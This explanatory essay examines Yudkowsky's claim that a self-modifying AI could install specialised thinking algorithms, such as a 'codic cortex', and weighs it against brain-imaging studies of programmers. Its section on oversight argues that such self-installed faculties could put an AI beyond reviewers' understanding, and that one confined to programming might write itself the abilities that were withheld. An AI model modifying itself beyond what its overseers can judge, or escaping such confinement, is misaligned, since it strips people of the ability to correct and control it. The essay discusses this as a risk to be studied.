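# Self-modifying AI and specialised algorithms for thinking that humans lack

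## The claim and the terms it uses

Self-modifying AI is artificial intelligence that can change the program, or the learned settings, behind its own behaviour. Computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since their field began, as Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. Much of the discussion since then has been about how fast such a system might improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, has also claimed that an AI that can rewrite itself might come to handle a wider range of problems than people can, because it could give itself ways of thinking that the human brain lacks.

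The claim comes from a few lines of *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia article first published on Arbital, a website of explanatory pages, and now hosted on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky writes there that a sufficiently advanced AI able to rewrite its own code might have more generally applicable intelligence than humans. For example, it might easily write code without bugs by "giving itself specialized cognitive algorithms for programming". He thinks people program so badly partly because they have to use the visual and auditory cortex, which evolved for other work and which he calls "savanna-specialized tiger-evasion modules".

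The passage is hedged and describes only a possibility. The AI "might" be more general, programming is only an example, and the borrowed faculties are only one reason for human bugs. But the passage condenses a fairly long argument, and several of its terms need defining before anyone can test the claim.

### Chimpanzees, bees and beavers

Yudkowsky explains general intelligence by comparing species. According to the article, humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn a far wider variety of things. A bee hatches able to build hives and a beaver builds dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. In an earlier essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky adds that neither animal worked out its own craft from scratch or could work out the other's.

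The companion article *Artificial General Intelligence* mentions that people drive cars and do algebra, though our ancestors' surroundings held nothing similar. Evolution cannot have prepared people separately for every such task, so whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack must help in many domains at once. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that tasks which look different can need some of the same underlying mental work. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between captaining a ship and forging an anvil. Someone who knows about the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, might notice that both need motor control with constant error correction, and that a brain better at such control would be better at both. Yudkowsky calls this example hugely oversimplified.

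He also distinguishes general intelligence from human-level ability and from IQ. A mind could be weaker than ours overall and still learn very widely, for instance if it lacked our inherited talents for running and throwing stones. IQ concerns variation among people, so it does little to explain how intelligence works at all, just as ranking pigeons by how well they fly would do little to help someone build the first aeroplane.

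General intelligence also does not mean the ability to solve every problem, because no reasoner can be perfectly general. Suppose someone picks a long random string and scrambles it with a hash function, a procedure that is easy to run forwards and, if it is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A trivial program that stores the original string can then name it, while a general reasoner given only the scrambled version cannot. Yudkowsky regards it as a fallacy to conclude from the impossibility of perfect generality that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is unremarkable.

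### General intelligence, generality and specialised algorithms

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones that the system was not built for. It comes in degrees, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate with game-playing programs in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not even play checkers. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, also broke records at chess and did well at Atari video games, but it could not do everyday tasks such as fetching milk from a shop.

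*Generality* is how wide a range of domains a system can handle or learn to handle. It is distinct from skill in any single domain. Deep Blue, for example, was very good at chess but had very little generality. Yudkowsky and Soares advise paying more attention to how much a system can learn than to how much it already knows. They illustrate this with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store and the office. Beth studies a map, plans each trip more slowly, and can find her way to places she has never visited. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality, although Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of universal intelligence in 2007.

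A *specialised cognitive algorithm* is a procedure within a system's thinking that exploits the structure of one domain. The visual cortex does this for images. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same surface, and a procedure that assumes this can pick out an object from much less evidence than one that assumes nothing. In a domain without surfaces, this assumption is useless or misleading.

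### What a system changes when it modifies itself

*Self-modification* means that a system changes the program, weights or learning rule that produces its own behaviour. Most present AI systems are neural networks. What a neural network computes depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training sets, and a current model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. The learning rule is the procedure that adjusts the weights in response to data. The phrase "rewrite its own code" suggests a programmer editing lines of text, so it fits these systems less well than it fitted AI programs written by hand. *Resources for Chapter 2*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes today's AIs as code running on computers, yet unlike traditional handcrafted software. A neural network would probably give itself a new algorithm by changing its weights or the process that produces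 them.

A third place to make changes is the *scaffold*, the ordinary code that developers usually put around a language model (a neural network trained on text) to give it prompts, tools, memory and a working procedure. According to Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, the agents that people now describe as self-improving mostly change components like these. *Recursive self-improvement* loosely means improvement in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next, but the newsletter reserves the term for systems that would improve the model-building process itself, including its data, architectures and training methods. An agent that rewrites its scaffold modifies itself if the scaffold counts as part of the agent, but the weights of its language model stay the same.

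### Algorithms and artefacts

When an AI writes an excellent sorting program, it has produced an *artefact*, a program or result that exists outside it, but it may still think exactly as it did before. The Arbital passage concerns a different case, in which the system acquires an algorithm that it thinks with. The two cases are easy to confuse when the subject is programming, because the system writes code in both.

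Yudkowsky has long insisted on this distinction for humans too. He points out that inventing Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, did not make its inventor someone who reasons by it. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, his blog post of December 2008, separates the brain's algorithms from the knowledge people gain with them, from methods such as science, and from the things people make. On his account, the knowledge, methods and products have changed enormously over the last ten thousand years, while the brain has stayed much the same. Robin Hanson, the economist with whom he was debating, replied that almost anything looks new or familiar depending on which abstraction one chooses, and that the issue is which abstractions are useful here. That is a fair challenge, and some ordinary cases help to show how useful the distinction can be.

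A pocket calculator's procedure for multiplying exploits the structure of arithmetic, so in that respect it resembles a specialised cognitive algorithm. For the person using it, however, the calculator is an artefact. She enters the digits and reads off the answer, and the steps in between play no part in her thinking. The same is true when a language model calls a calculator program through its scaffold and gets a number back. The person and the calculator together form a larger system that does contain the procedure, but the person still lacks it. Anyone who distinguishes cognitive algorithms from artefacts therefore has to say first which system they mean.

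A chess engine can be both an artefact and an algorithm for thinking. Deep Blue was an artefact to the engineers who built it, and building it did not make them grandmasters. But Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through the possible ones, so the search was also an algorithm that the machine thought with, at least in a thin sense of "thought". Elsewhere in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky contrasts Deep Blue with the world champion Garry Kasparov. He says that Deep Blue searched the raw tree of moves, whereas Kasparov searched the compressed regularities of the game. Two quite different algorithms can therefore be used in the same domain.

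Mental arithmetic is harder to classify. Someone who has learned to multiply 47 by 6 in her head splits it into 40 times 6 and 7 times 6, then adds 240 and 42 to get 282. The procedure runs in her own thinking, without a device, and exploits the way numbers break into tens and units. By the definition above it is a specialised cognitive algorithm, and people acquire such algorithms all the time. But she carries out each step consciously, using a memory and an inner voice that did not evolve for the purpose, and she loses track if the numbers get long. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* likens the brain to a protected interpreter, because it runs whatever people learn but their learning does not redesign it. Practice changes connections in her brain, but it does not give her a new cortical area for multiplication or a different way of learning.

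A mind can work through a procedure step by step, using machinery that serves other purposes, or the procedure can be part of the machinery itself. This difference is more interesting than whether the mind has the procedure at all. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could redesign itself down to the machine code, with no part of its thinking protected from change. A built-in procedure for programming would be a faculty that perceives what code does somewhat as people perceive a scene.

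### Specialised parts and a more general whole

It is somewhat odd to claim that specialised algorithms would make an AI more general than people, when bees and beavers were examples of narrowness because of their specialised skills. Many researchers treat specialisation and generality as opposites. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general, and argue that AI should specialise rather than strive for generality.

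Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing a specialised whole from a specialised part. An animal that can only build hives is specialised as a whole, whereas a heart is a specialised part that serves everything the animal does. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) uses the heart to argue that human intelligence is a large system of interdependent parts, many of them specialised for internal jobs rather than for particular skills in the outside world. He also does not think that a generic method, such as training a neural network, makes a general mind just because one can apply it to almost any problem.

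The heart example doesn't resolve the question, because an algorithm for programming looks more like hive-building than like pumping blood. Yudkowsky's argument needs a further claim, and *General intelligence* makes it later, saying that the ability to improve one's own internal algorithms is "itself a kind of General Ability", since it would let a system acquire many other specialised abilities faster than human brains could. A beaver is limited to building dams, but a creature that could write itself whatever instinct a situation called for would be limited only by which instincts it could write.

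### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People program with faculties that evolved for other tasks.
2. Algorithms better suited to programming are possible.
3. A self-modifying system could find such algorithms and install them in itself.
4. A system able to do this across many domains would be more general than people.
5. Skill at programming would feed back into further self-modification and speed the growth of the system's capabilities.

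The Arbital passage states premise 1 without qualification and hedges premises 2 and 3 with a single "might". Premise 4 is needed to extend the argument from one domain to many, because an AI that improved only at programming would not be any more general.

The feedback in premise 5 distinguishes programming from skills such as chess. An AI is software, so it could use its programming skill to modify itself. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quotes Richard Socher, the chief executive of You.com, making this point: "AI is code, and AI can code." Yudkowsky's version is that an AI with a high level of specialised programming ability might acquire other specialised abilities more easily than a human could, because human brains cannot evolve new cortical areas in the time available.

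He is right to keep this separate from the claim about generality, because either could be true without the other. A system might widen its range slowly, under constant human guidance. It might also quickly surpass people just because it runs faster and shares information between its copies more easily, without having better algorithms.

### The worry about oversight

*Oversight* is people's ability to judge what an AI system does, to correct it, and to approve or refuse changes to it. So far people have managed to understand the specialised skills of other creatures. One contributor to the online discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* remarks that some animals may have better algorithms than ours for their own niches, but we do not see octopuses profiting from sequences of actions that we are fundamentally unable to understand. If the five premises hold, an AI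 could be the first exception. People could still read and run the programs it wrote, but the algorithm it thought with would be harder to understand, especially if the system had put that algorithm into its own weights. A reviewer who had to approve such a change would be judging a faculty that her own mind lacks.

Confining an AI to one kind of work might not help for long, either. That depends on how far apart domains are, and *General intelligence* gives an example of each extreme. An AI that can drive blue cars can almost drive red ones already, whereas a program can play perfect noughts and crosses without being any closer to doing anything else. An AI that people had restricted to programming would be more like the driving AI if it could write itself the abilities they had left out.

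## Whether human brains are poorly suited to programming

The first premise is that people program with faculties that evolved for other tasks. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, a paper on the brains of programmers, puts the age of programming at about 100 years. That is four or five generations, far too few for natural selection to have built a new part of the brain.

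"Poorly suited" could mean that human brains have no part that evolved for programming, that they can't develop an efficient one through practice, or that people use good procedures but are held back by slow neurons and a small memory. The first would do little by itself to support Yudkowsky's argument, because practice might make up for the missing part.

### The evolutionary argument

Yudkowsky took his picture of the mind from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. They see the mind as many specialised parts, each shaped by natural selection to solve a problem that our ancestors met repeatedly. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong essay that argues against this view, quotes their description of the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". These programs do jobs such as recognising faces, foraging and watching for predators.

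A complex organ, such as one for code, depends on many genes that work together. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a simplified eye that needs five independent genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene occurred in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have all five. A gene that is useful only alongside the others therefore cannot spread until the others are common. Evolution has no foresight, so each step must be useful when it appears, and a century is too short for such an organ to evolve. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that a few people are born with an organ for code that others lack.

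The 2002 paper also explains why new kinds of thinking would reuse older brain systems. Sensory brain tissue already existed and used energy even when idle, so reusing it took fewer genetic changes than building a separate system. Yudkowsky's remark about programmers and their visual and auditory cortex applies this idea to programming. It makes two claims, that programmers rely on older systems and that the important ones are sensory. Brain scans provide some evidence on both claims.

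### Which parts of the brain people use to read code

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with the activity of nearby neurons. In December 2020, two groups published fMRI studies of people reading programs. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, compared two brain systems that might support code comprehension. The language system is a set of mostly left-sided regions that respond to speech and writing. The multiple demand network is a set of frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain that become active in many kinds of hard thinking, including attention, planning and working memory tasks.

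The researchers scanned 24 adults who knew the programming language Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a language of picture blocks for young children. The participants worked out what short programs would do. They also read problems that described the same operations in English, so that the researchers could separate reading code from carrying out its instructions. The multiple demand network responded strongly to both programming languages, and more strongly to code than to the matching sentences, although people generally took longer over the sentences. The language system responded less to code than to sentences, and it responded no more to ScratchJr than to nonsense words.

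Ivanova and colleagues also searched the whole brain for regions that responded specifically to code. Every region that responded to Python also responded to a test of spatial memory. A few regions responded more strongly to ScratchJr than to the memory test, but they were visual areas and were probably responding to its colourful icons.

In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied fifteen programmers with about eleven years' experience on average. The programmers read a five-line Python function, saw an input, and judged whether a proposed output was right. In the control task, they memorised scrambled functions, which contained the same words and symbols but made no sense. Real code produced more activity than scrambled code in a mostly left-sided network of frontal and parietal regions. People were slower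 on the scrambled code, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

The patterns of activity also carried information about the programs. Half the functions contained a "for" loop, which repeats a step, and half contained an "if" conditional, which carries out a step only when some condition holds. A computer classifier used activity in the main frontal, parietal and temporal regions to identify which kind a person was reading. It was right 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With activity from early visual cortex, it was right only 56 per cent of the time.

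These results are evidence against the claim that the important borrowed systems are sensory, because the regions that stand out when people understand code are the ones they use for reasoning and keeping track of rules. But vision could still play a large role. People were looking at text or pictures in every condition, and the comparisons cancel out any activity the conditions share.

The two groups describe the borrowed system differently, which affects how poorly suited to programming it seems. Ivanova and colleagues emphasise general resources that people need for almost any demanding problem. Liu and colleagues also tested their participants on logic, algebra, language and simple rule-following, and found that code overlapped most with logic. The overlaps with the other three were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from one another. Liu and colleagues suggest that programmers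 reuse machinery that evolved to handle simpler variables and rules.

If that is right, the machinery suits programming fairly well, but not perfectly. In formal logic, "if P then Q" leaves open whether Q is true when P is false, whereas Python skips the instruction after an "if" when the condition is false. Learners have to add such conventions to an ability they already have.

### Students before and after a first course

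*Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms* (Liu and Bedny, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, tested whether the ability comes first by scanning 22 college students before and after a one-semester introduction to Python. According to an earlier preprint by Bedny and Liu, the students read plain-English descriptions of algorithms in the first session and Python code in the second. The same left-sided reasoning network was active in both sessions. Its patterns of activity distinguished loops from conditionals both before and after the course, and the two sets of patterns had information in common.

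Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, quotes Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, as saying that by college age our brains already have "the neural foundations for programming", and that we might be born with the capacity to code. The last suggestion goes well beyond the data, because college students have had more than a decade of schooling and the scans cannot show how much of their logical ability comes from it. Telling a loop from a conditional is also a small part of programming. The 2020 experiments also used short snippets, and they tested only reading, not writing, debugging or work on the large systems in which people get lost.

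Language may contribute more than the earlier work suggested. *Language as "assistive technology" for programming* (Liu and Bedny, 2025), a conference poster, describes scans of 30 students who had finished a first Python course. Activity in the language network was low, but its patterns still differed between loops and conditionals, and its response peaked earlier than the reasoning network's. Liu and Bedny propose that the language network forms a quick impression of what the code means, which the reasoning regions then work out in detail. Of the imaging results, this comes closest to Yudkowsky's point about the auditory cortex, but the match is loose because the language network deals with meaning as well as sound.

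### What reading shows

Reading is the best-studied example of a skill that humans did not evolve to have. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and Ventura (2014) notes in *Let's face it* that this was too little time for a brain system devoted to recognising words to evolve. Yet people who learn to read develop a brain region that responds strongly to written words, called the visual word form area. It lies in roughly the same place on the underside of the left hemisphere in different readers.

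The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains this with a theory he calls *neuronal recycling*. A cultural invention needs a "neuronal niche". *A cultural side effect*, following Dehaene and his colleague Laurent Cohen, describes this as an existing system that already does something similar and can still change enough to take on the new job. For reading, the niche is a part of the visual system that recognises objects. It suits the task because it responds best to whatever is at the centre of gaze and has fairly direct connections to language areas. The new skill then competes with older ones for space, which *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* describes as the core of the theory.

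Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year of school, while the children looked at pictures of words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, a theoretical paper, reports that in studies that followed schoolchildren in this way, areas that had preferred tools or limbs developed a preference for words. It also mentions a comparison of adults in which the area that readers use for words responded to faces in people who could not read, whereas readers' responses to faces were largely on the right side of the brain. *The reading brain* leaves open where the area's original functions go, since people do not lose them when they learn to read.

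Reading therefore shows that people don't necessarily do a task badly just because nobody evolved to do it. Most literate adults recognise a word at a glance, using a brain region that training has tuned for the purpose. However, *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, a study of monkeys that had never learned letters, points out that on Dehaene's theory of neuronal recycling, a circuit's older function limits what the brain can most easily learn.

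So far researchers have not found an equivalent region for code. Ivanova and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Such a region might develop only after many years of professional work, it might be too fine-grained for fMRI to detect, or a network that people need for new problems throughout life might have to stay unspecialised. Age could also matter, because their Python programmers had started at 16 on average, about ten years later than the children in the reading study. A fair comparison would need people who had read code every day since early childhood.

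### The cortex as a uniform learning machine

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that the brain has a general learning procedure, and that nearly every significant mental algorithm is learned rather than evolved. The exceptions are the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small stock of simple circuits. The essay traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who discovered that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture.

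*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* draws its most striking evidence from cortex that has taken on a new function. In a study from 2000, researchers rerouted the nerve pathways from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed features typical of visual cortex and began to work as one, though not quite as well. Some blind people have learned to navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes, and scans from 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely with "visual" cortex. The paper also argues from the size of the genome. The primary visual cortex alone has some 200 million neurons, far too many for genes to specify each connection individually, so it takes less genetic information to specify a simple repeating pattern and leave the details to learning.

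The essay acknowledges that each function is found in the same place in almost every brain. This seems to favour evolved parts, but wiring may explain some of the regularity. *A number-form area in the blind* discusses an area for number symbols that has a consistent position in blind and sighted people and is separate from the area for letters, even though a zero looks like the letter O. The paper proposes that the number area's connections to much older areas for quantity determine where it develops. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* takes a middle position, in which an area can receive new kinds of input and learn new skills but keeps its general type of job.

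This dispute matters less to premise 1 than it first appears. If the cortex is a general learner, programmers lose nothing by having ancestors who never programmed, and a faculty for code could develop with practice. If the cortex consists largely of evolved parts, practice can still retune them, as it does for reading. But showing that people *can* learn something does not show how efficiently they end up doing it, and the physicist David Deutsch's view that people are universal explainers is also about whether they can learn it. To judge efficiency, we need to look at people who have practised a great deal.

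### What expert programmers have learned

Ikutani, Kubo and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Programmers Have Fine-Tuned Cortical Representations of Source Code*, scanned the brains of 30 young programmers. Ten ranked in the top fifth on AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, ten were in the next tier and ten were novices. Participants had ten seconds to look at a program of about 26 lines before choosing which of four categories, such as sorting, it belonged to. They were right 76 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and those with higher contest ratings did better.

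The researchers then trained classifiers to identify the kind of program from each person's brain activity. In seven regions across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, the classifiers were more accurate for people who were better at the task. Activity in one area on the left side also reflected the specific algorithm, such as which of three sorting methods a program used. This too was clearer in the better performers, although nobody had asked them to notice the difference.

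Ikutani and colleagues conclude that experts have representations specialised for programming. This is the best evidence that skilled programmers do more than work through instructions using general reasoning. One of the seven regions is in the high-level visual cortex, and the researchers suggest that training may have tuned it to speed up understanding. Yudkowsky was perhaps right to mention the visual cortex, but in experts it may have partly adapted to code. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and some people may take up programming contests because they were already good at such tasks. The seven regions are also scattered, and together they fall well short of a codic cortex.

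Other researchers have had trouble finding any mark of expertise in the brain. Ivanova and colleagues saw no significant link between proficiency and overall activity, though their samples were small. Karas, Gold and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Programmers Without Programming*, say that scans of people doing programming tasks have not shown systematic differences by experience. They analysed scans of 96 programmers and 54 non-programmers at rest, and found that the programmers had stronger connections between regions involved in language, mathematics and attention. But the non-programmers' scans came from a separate study, and the "experts" were 13 students with more than four years' experience. Years of practice are also a crude measure of skill. Ikutani's group cites repeated findings of huge differences in productivity between programmers with equal experience, which is a good reason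 to use contest ratings instead.

Psychologists often explain expertise by *chunking*, the grouping of several items into one familiar unit. Chunking helps because working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few units. A novice reading a sorting routine may have to keep track of two loops, an index and a temporary variable, whereas an expert recognises a bubble sort and has one thing to remember. The results of the ten-second task fit this explanation, although the task did not test memory directly. So do the behavioural studies that Ikutani and colleagues summarise, in which novices build up a program's meaning from the text while experts can start from its likely purpose and work down to the details.

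*Programming ability prediction* says that few studies have examined how working memory relates to programming ability. It reports that working-memory capacity predicted students' programming ability, and that measurements of blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex could distinguish novices from advanced students. These results are consistent with working memory being a bottleneck, but they do not show that it causes most of the difference between good and bad programmers.

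Chunking makes better use of a small memory but doesn't enlarge it. A function with ten independent "if" statements in a row has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes through it, because each statement doubles the number. Programmers don't follow all of these in their heads. They look for a regularity that lets them ignore most of the routes, and if they misjudge it, they may leave a bug.

### Which version of the premise survives

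Premise 1 is true if it means only that no part of the human brain evolved for programming, because programming is too recent. Even the argument in the essay on universal learning is consistent with that claim.

Whether people also lack an efficient *learned* faculty for code is still open. Ivanova and colleagues found no region that specialises in it, but their participants had started late and had been programming for only about six years on average. The contest programmers had something more finely tuned, and the students could represent loops and conditionals before their first lesson. Brain scans also do not measure efficiency, because whether a circuit is shared or dedicated does not show how good its procedure is. Showing that the human procedure is inefficient would require comparing it with a better one, which scans of programmers cannot provide.

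*Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* calls the number of bugs per thousand lines of finished code "astonishingly high" after decades of work on reliability. That is good evidence that people find programming hard, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from relying on mental faculties borrowed from other tasks, and how much from haste, poor communication or the size of modern software.

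The claim that human brains have tight limits on memory and speed is easier to defend. People understand code with a brain network that they also use for working memory, and Yudkowsky puts the speed of biological neurons at 200 cycles a second, while computer chips run at billions. But these limits give his argument the least support, because a machine with more memory and faster parts could escape them while using the same procedures as humans.

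Yudkowsky, who has compared human programmers to a blind painter, clearly means more than that they are slow. He needs a reason to think that a different procedure would beat running the same one faster, and a function with ten "if" statements suggests one. Each added "if" can double the number of routes through the code, so a programmer who checks every route and doubles her speed can handle only one more "if" in the same time. If she could see which routes mattered, she might not have to check most of them.

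## A specialised faculty for understanding code

Suppose each of those ten "if" statements adds a fee to a bill when some condition holds, and the programmer wants to know whether the bill can fall below zero. She could check all 1,024 routes, or she could check only that the bill starts at zero and that none of the ten fees is negative. If those eleven quick checks pass, no route can take the bill below zero. The second method needs only one more check for each further "if" statement.

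In programming, an *invariant* is a condition that holds at every step, such as "the bill is not negative". People can find invariants, but it takes effort and they have to think to look for them. In premise 2 of his argument, Yudkowsky claimed that algorithms better suited to programming are possible. He imagined a mind that would notice such regularities in code as directly as people notice edges and surfaces. He called this sense a *codic modality* or, by analogy with the visual cortex, a *codic cortex*.

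Yudkowsky described the idea on a mailing list in May 2000 and developed it in the 2002 paper, which he published in a book in 2007. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", so neither text is a safe guide to how he would build an AI now. But the later Arbital passage repeats the central idea in a sentence, and the early texts explain what he meant by it.

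### Seeing code rather than writing it

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) writes, "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code." He intends the comparison with vision to be exact. The visual system picks out the edge of a knife as a contrast in brightness before the viewer thinks about what a sharp edge is for. A codic cortex would likewise pick out features of a program before the AI had any view about the program's purpose.

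Two of his low-level features involve pointers. A pointer is a variable that holds the address of something in memory, and a null pointer points to nothing. A program that follows a null pointer will usually crash, so careful programmers check first. One feature is the absence of such a check. Another is a guarantee that the incoming pointer is never null, which makes the missing check harmless. Higher-level features include modularity, which is how far a program divides into parts that someone can understand and change separately. The faculty might even register elegance, though it would not make the AI want its code to be elegant.

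Yudkowsky contrasts this faculty with how a person reads a program that plays noughts and crosses. The person goes line by line, recalls what each line should do, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. The argument can be wrong, and then the program needs debugging. Unless the program is very small, the person also loses track of how the parts correspond, and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. An AI with the faculty would take in all the code and all its features at once, as far as its working memory allowed.

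He admits that a list of features like the missing pointer check is still too rigid to count as perception. As one remedy, he suggests simulating each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which would give a blurred statistical picture of what the line does.

The faculty would also indirectly help an AI write code. Yudkowsky proposes in the 2002 paper that each feature detector should also run in reverse, so that an AI could start from a concept and fill in an image that fits it. An AI that had learned to see what programs for noughts and crosses have in common could then imagine a new one.

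### Compilers, spreadsheets and Deep Blue

Plenty of software already analyses code. An optimising compiler, which translates a program into faster machine instructions, has to work out facts about the program, such as which results it never uses. Yudkowsky grants that a codic cortex would share some features with a compiler, much as the visual cortex shares some with a video game. But he says that a sensory modality has to belong to a larger mind and supply it with material for concepts. A compiler uses its analysis to produce machine code, not to form concepts.

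He rejects the spreadsheet for the same reason. It represents budgets well, and an AI with a real sense for budgets might contain much of the same structure, but a spreadsheet alone supports neither concepts nor introspection. Deep Blue fails slightly differently because, as he understood its design, it extracted features from individual chess positions but not from the tree it searched, so it would never detect a pattern recurring throughout the tree. It also played very well without a larger mind around it, whereas he thinks a sensory modality alone is helpless. He concedes that this last argument does not hold by definition, but defends it as true in practice. Kasparov also lacked a chess cortex and relied on very good concepts built on ordinary vision.

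On this account, a faculty differs from a tool mostly in how it connects to the rest of the mind. The same pointer analysis could be a tool when it prints a warning for a programmer to read, and part of a faculty when its results feed straight into an AI's thinking. That makes premise 2 easier to accept, because some of the necessary algorithms already exist in tools. It also makes the benefit harder to estimate, because nobody can tell from a compiler's success how much a mind would gain from perceiving what the compiler's analysis finds.

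### The blind painter

Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who puts down one pixel at a time. He thinks this is why programs are fragile. He concludes that an AI with a codic modality, a specialised faculty for understanding code, might program better than people before it matched their general intelligence.

He argues that this faculty could come early because sensory systems depend less on the rest of the mind than concepts or deliberation do. Programmers might therefore build one directly, before they understood how to build a general mind. He suggests three senses for a primitive AI: one for billiard balls, one for a large Go board and, hardest of the three, one for code in a simple interpreted language. He also draws an analogy with compilers. An expert can sometimes still beat a compiler on a short stretch of machine code, but hardly anyone writes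 whole programs that way, because people get bored and cannot work on every line nearly as thoroughly as a compiler does. The AI he imagines would have the compiler's advantage at higher levels of design too, and would not lose its place when its short-term memory filled up.

In this early version, human programmers give the AI its faculty, whereas in the Arbital passage the AI gives itself one, which requires much more of the AI.

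The painter comparison is overstated. The 2002 paper itself gives a second cause for the fragility of programs. Flipping a random bit in an ordinary program will often crash it, whereas a small random change to a neural network usually makes it only slightly worse. Yudkowsky attributes this difference partly to how people program and partly to how computer chips work, and a better programmer would still be writing for the same chips. The brain scans of contest programmers also suggest that experts have something better than pixel-by-pixel drawing.

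People can also become competent in a domain for which they have no sense. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) mentions four-dimensional objects, which nobody can visualise. People can still find ways to represent them and predict their properties, and this gets easier with practice. Someone who could see in four dimensions might find the same geometry trivial, but the example doesn't show how much slower and less reliable people are without that sense.

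### Two programs for one function

Yudkowsky uses colour vision to explain what a sense for code would have to detect. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along roughly five to seven dimensions, but the human eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. The psychologist Roger Shepard attributed this number to daylight, which measurements under 622 natural conditions had shown to vary along three dimensions. Three channels miss some real differences between surfaces, but they are just enough to compensate for the lighting, so people see an object as the same colour at noon and at sunset and can recognise it again.

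He asks what a faculty for code would need to extract to perceive two different listings as the same piece of code. His example is the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

A naive recursive program follows the definition. To find the *n*th number, F(*n*), it calls itself twice, to find F(*n* − 1) and F(*n* − 2), and adds the results. It stops calling itself when it reaches F(1) = 1 or F(0) = 0. The other program is a loop. It stores two neighbouring numbers, starting with 0 and 1, and replaces them with the next pair until it reaches F(*n*).

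Both programs give 832,040 for the 30th number, but they do very different amounts of work. If C(*n*) is the number of calls that the recursive program makes, counting the original one, then C(0) = C(1) = 1 and

C(*n*) = 1 + C(*n* − 1) + C(*n* − 2), which works out as C(*n*) = 2F(*n* + 1) − 1.

The recursive program makes 15 calls to compute the fifth Fibonacci number. For the 30th, it makes 2 × 1,346,269 − 1 = 2,692,537 calls, while the loop takes about 30 steps. Nearly all the extra work is repetition, since the recursive program works out F(2) from scratch 514,229 times. For the 60th, it would make more than five trillion calls, and the loop would take about 60 steps.

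To see that the programs compute the same function, a faculty would have to find their shared rule and starting values. The rule is explicit in the recursive code. In the loop, it is an unstated invariant: after *i* rounds, the two stored numbers are F(*i*) and F(*i* + 1).

To see the difference, the faculty would need to represent how each program does its work. A diagram of the numbers from F(0) to F(30), with arrows from each number to the two it depends on, is the same for both programs. The loop goes through the diagram once, whereas the recursive program recalculates the same numbers many times in a huge tree of calls. A mind that perceived both the diagram and the path through it would see one thing in what Yudkowsky calls two "orientations". He compares this to seeing a chess pawn upright and then slightly tilted, where we recognise the same pawn and also notice the tilt. A faculty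 that registered only the sameness would be dangerous to rely on, because it would treat a program that finishes at once and one that runs for hours as interchangeable.

The simulation method from his 2000 post would do part of this job. Running both programs on sample inputs would show that they give the same answers in different numbers of steps. But samples can miss errors. Suppose the loop stores its results in a common format that holds whole numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. The loop will be right up to the 46th Fibonacci number and wrong at the 47th, which is 2,971,215,073. Testing only the first 40 numbers would not reveal the error.

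Treating code as something to perceive is difficult because small details can change what a program does. Vision can discard small details, since a photograph with one altered pixel still shows the same wall. In a program, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" can make a loop run once too often, and a faculty that ignored such details would miss the bug. Programmers have even held a competition, the Underhanded C Contest, for code that looks innocent to a reader but secretly does harm.

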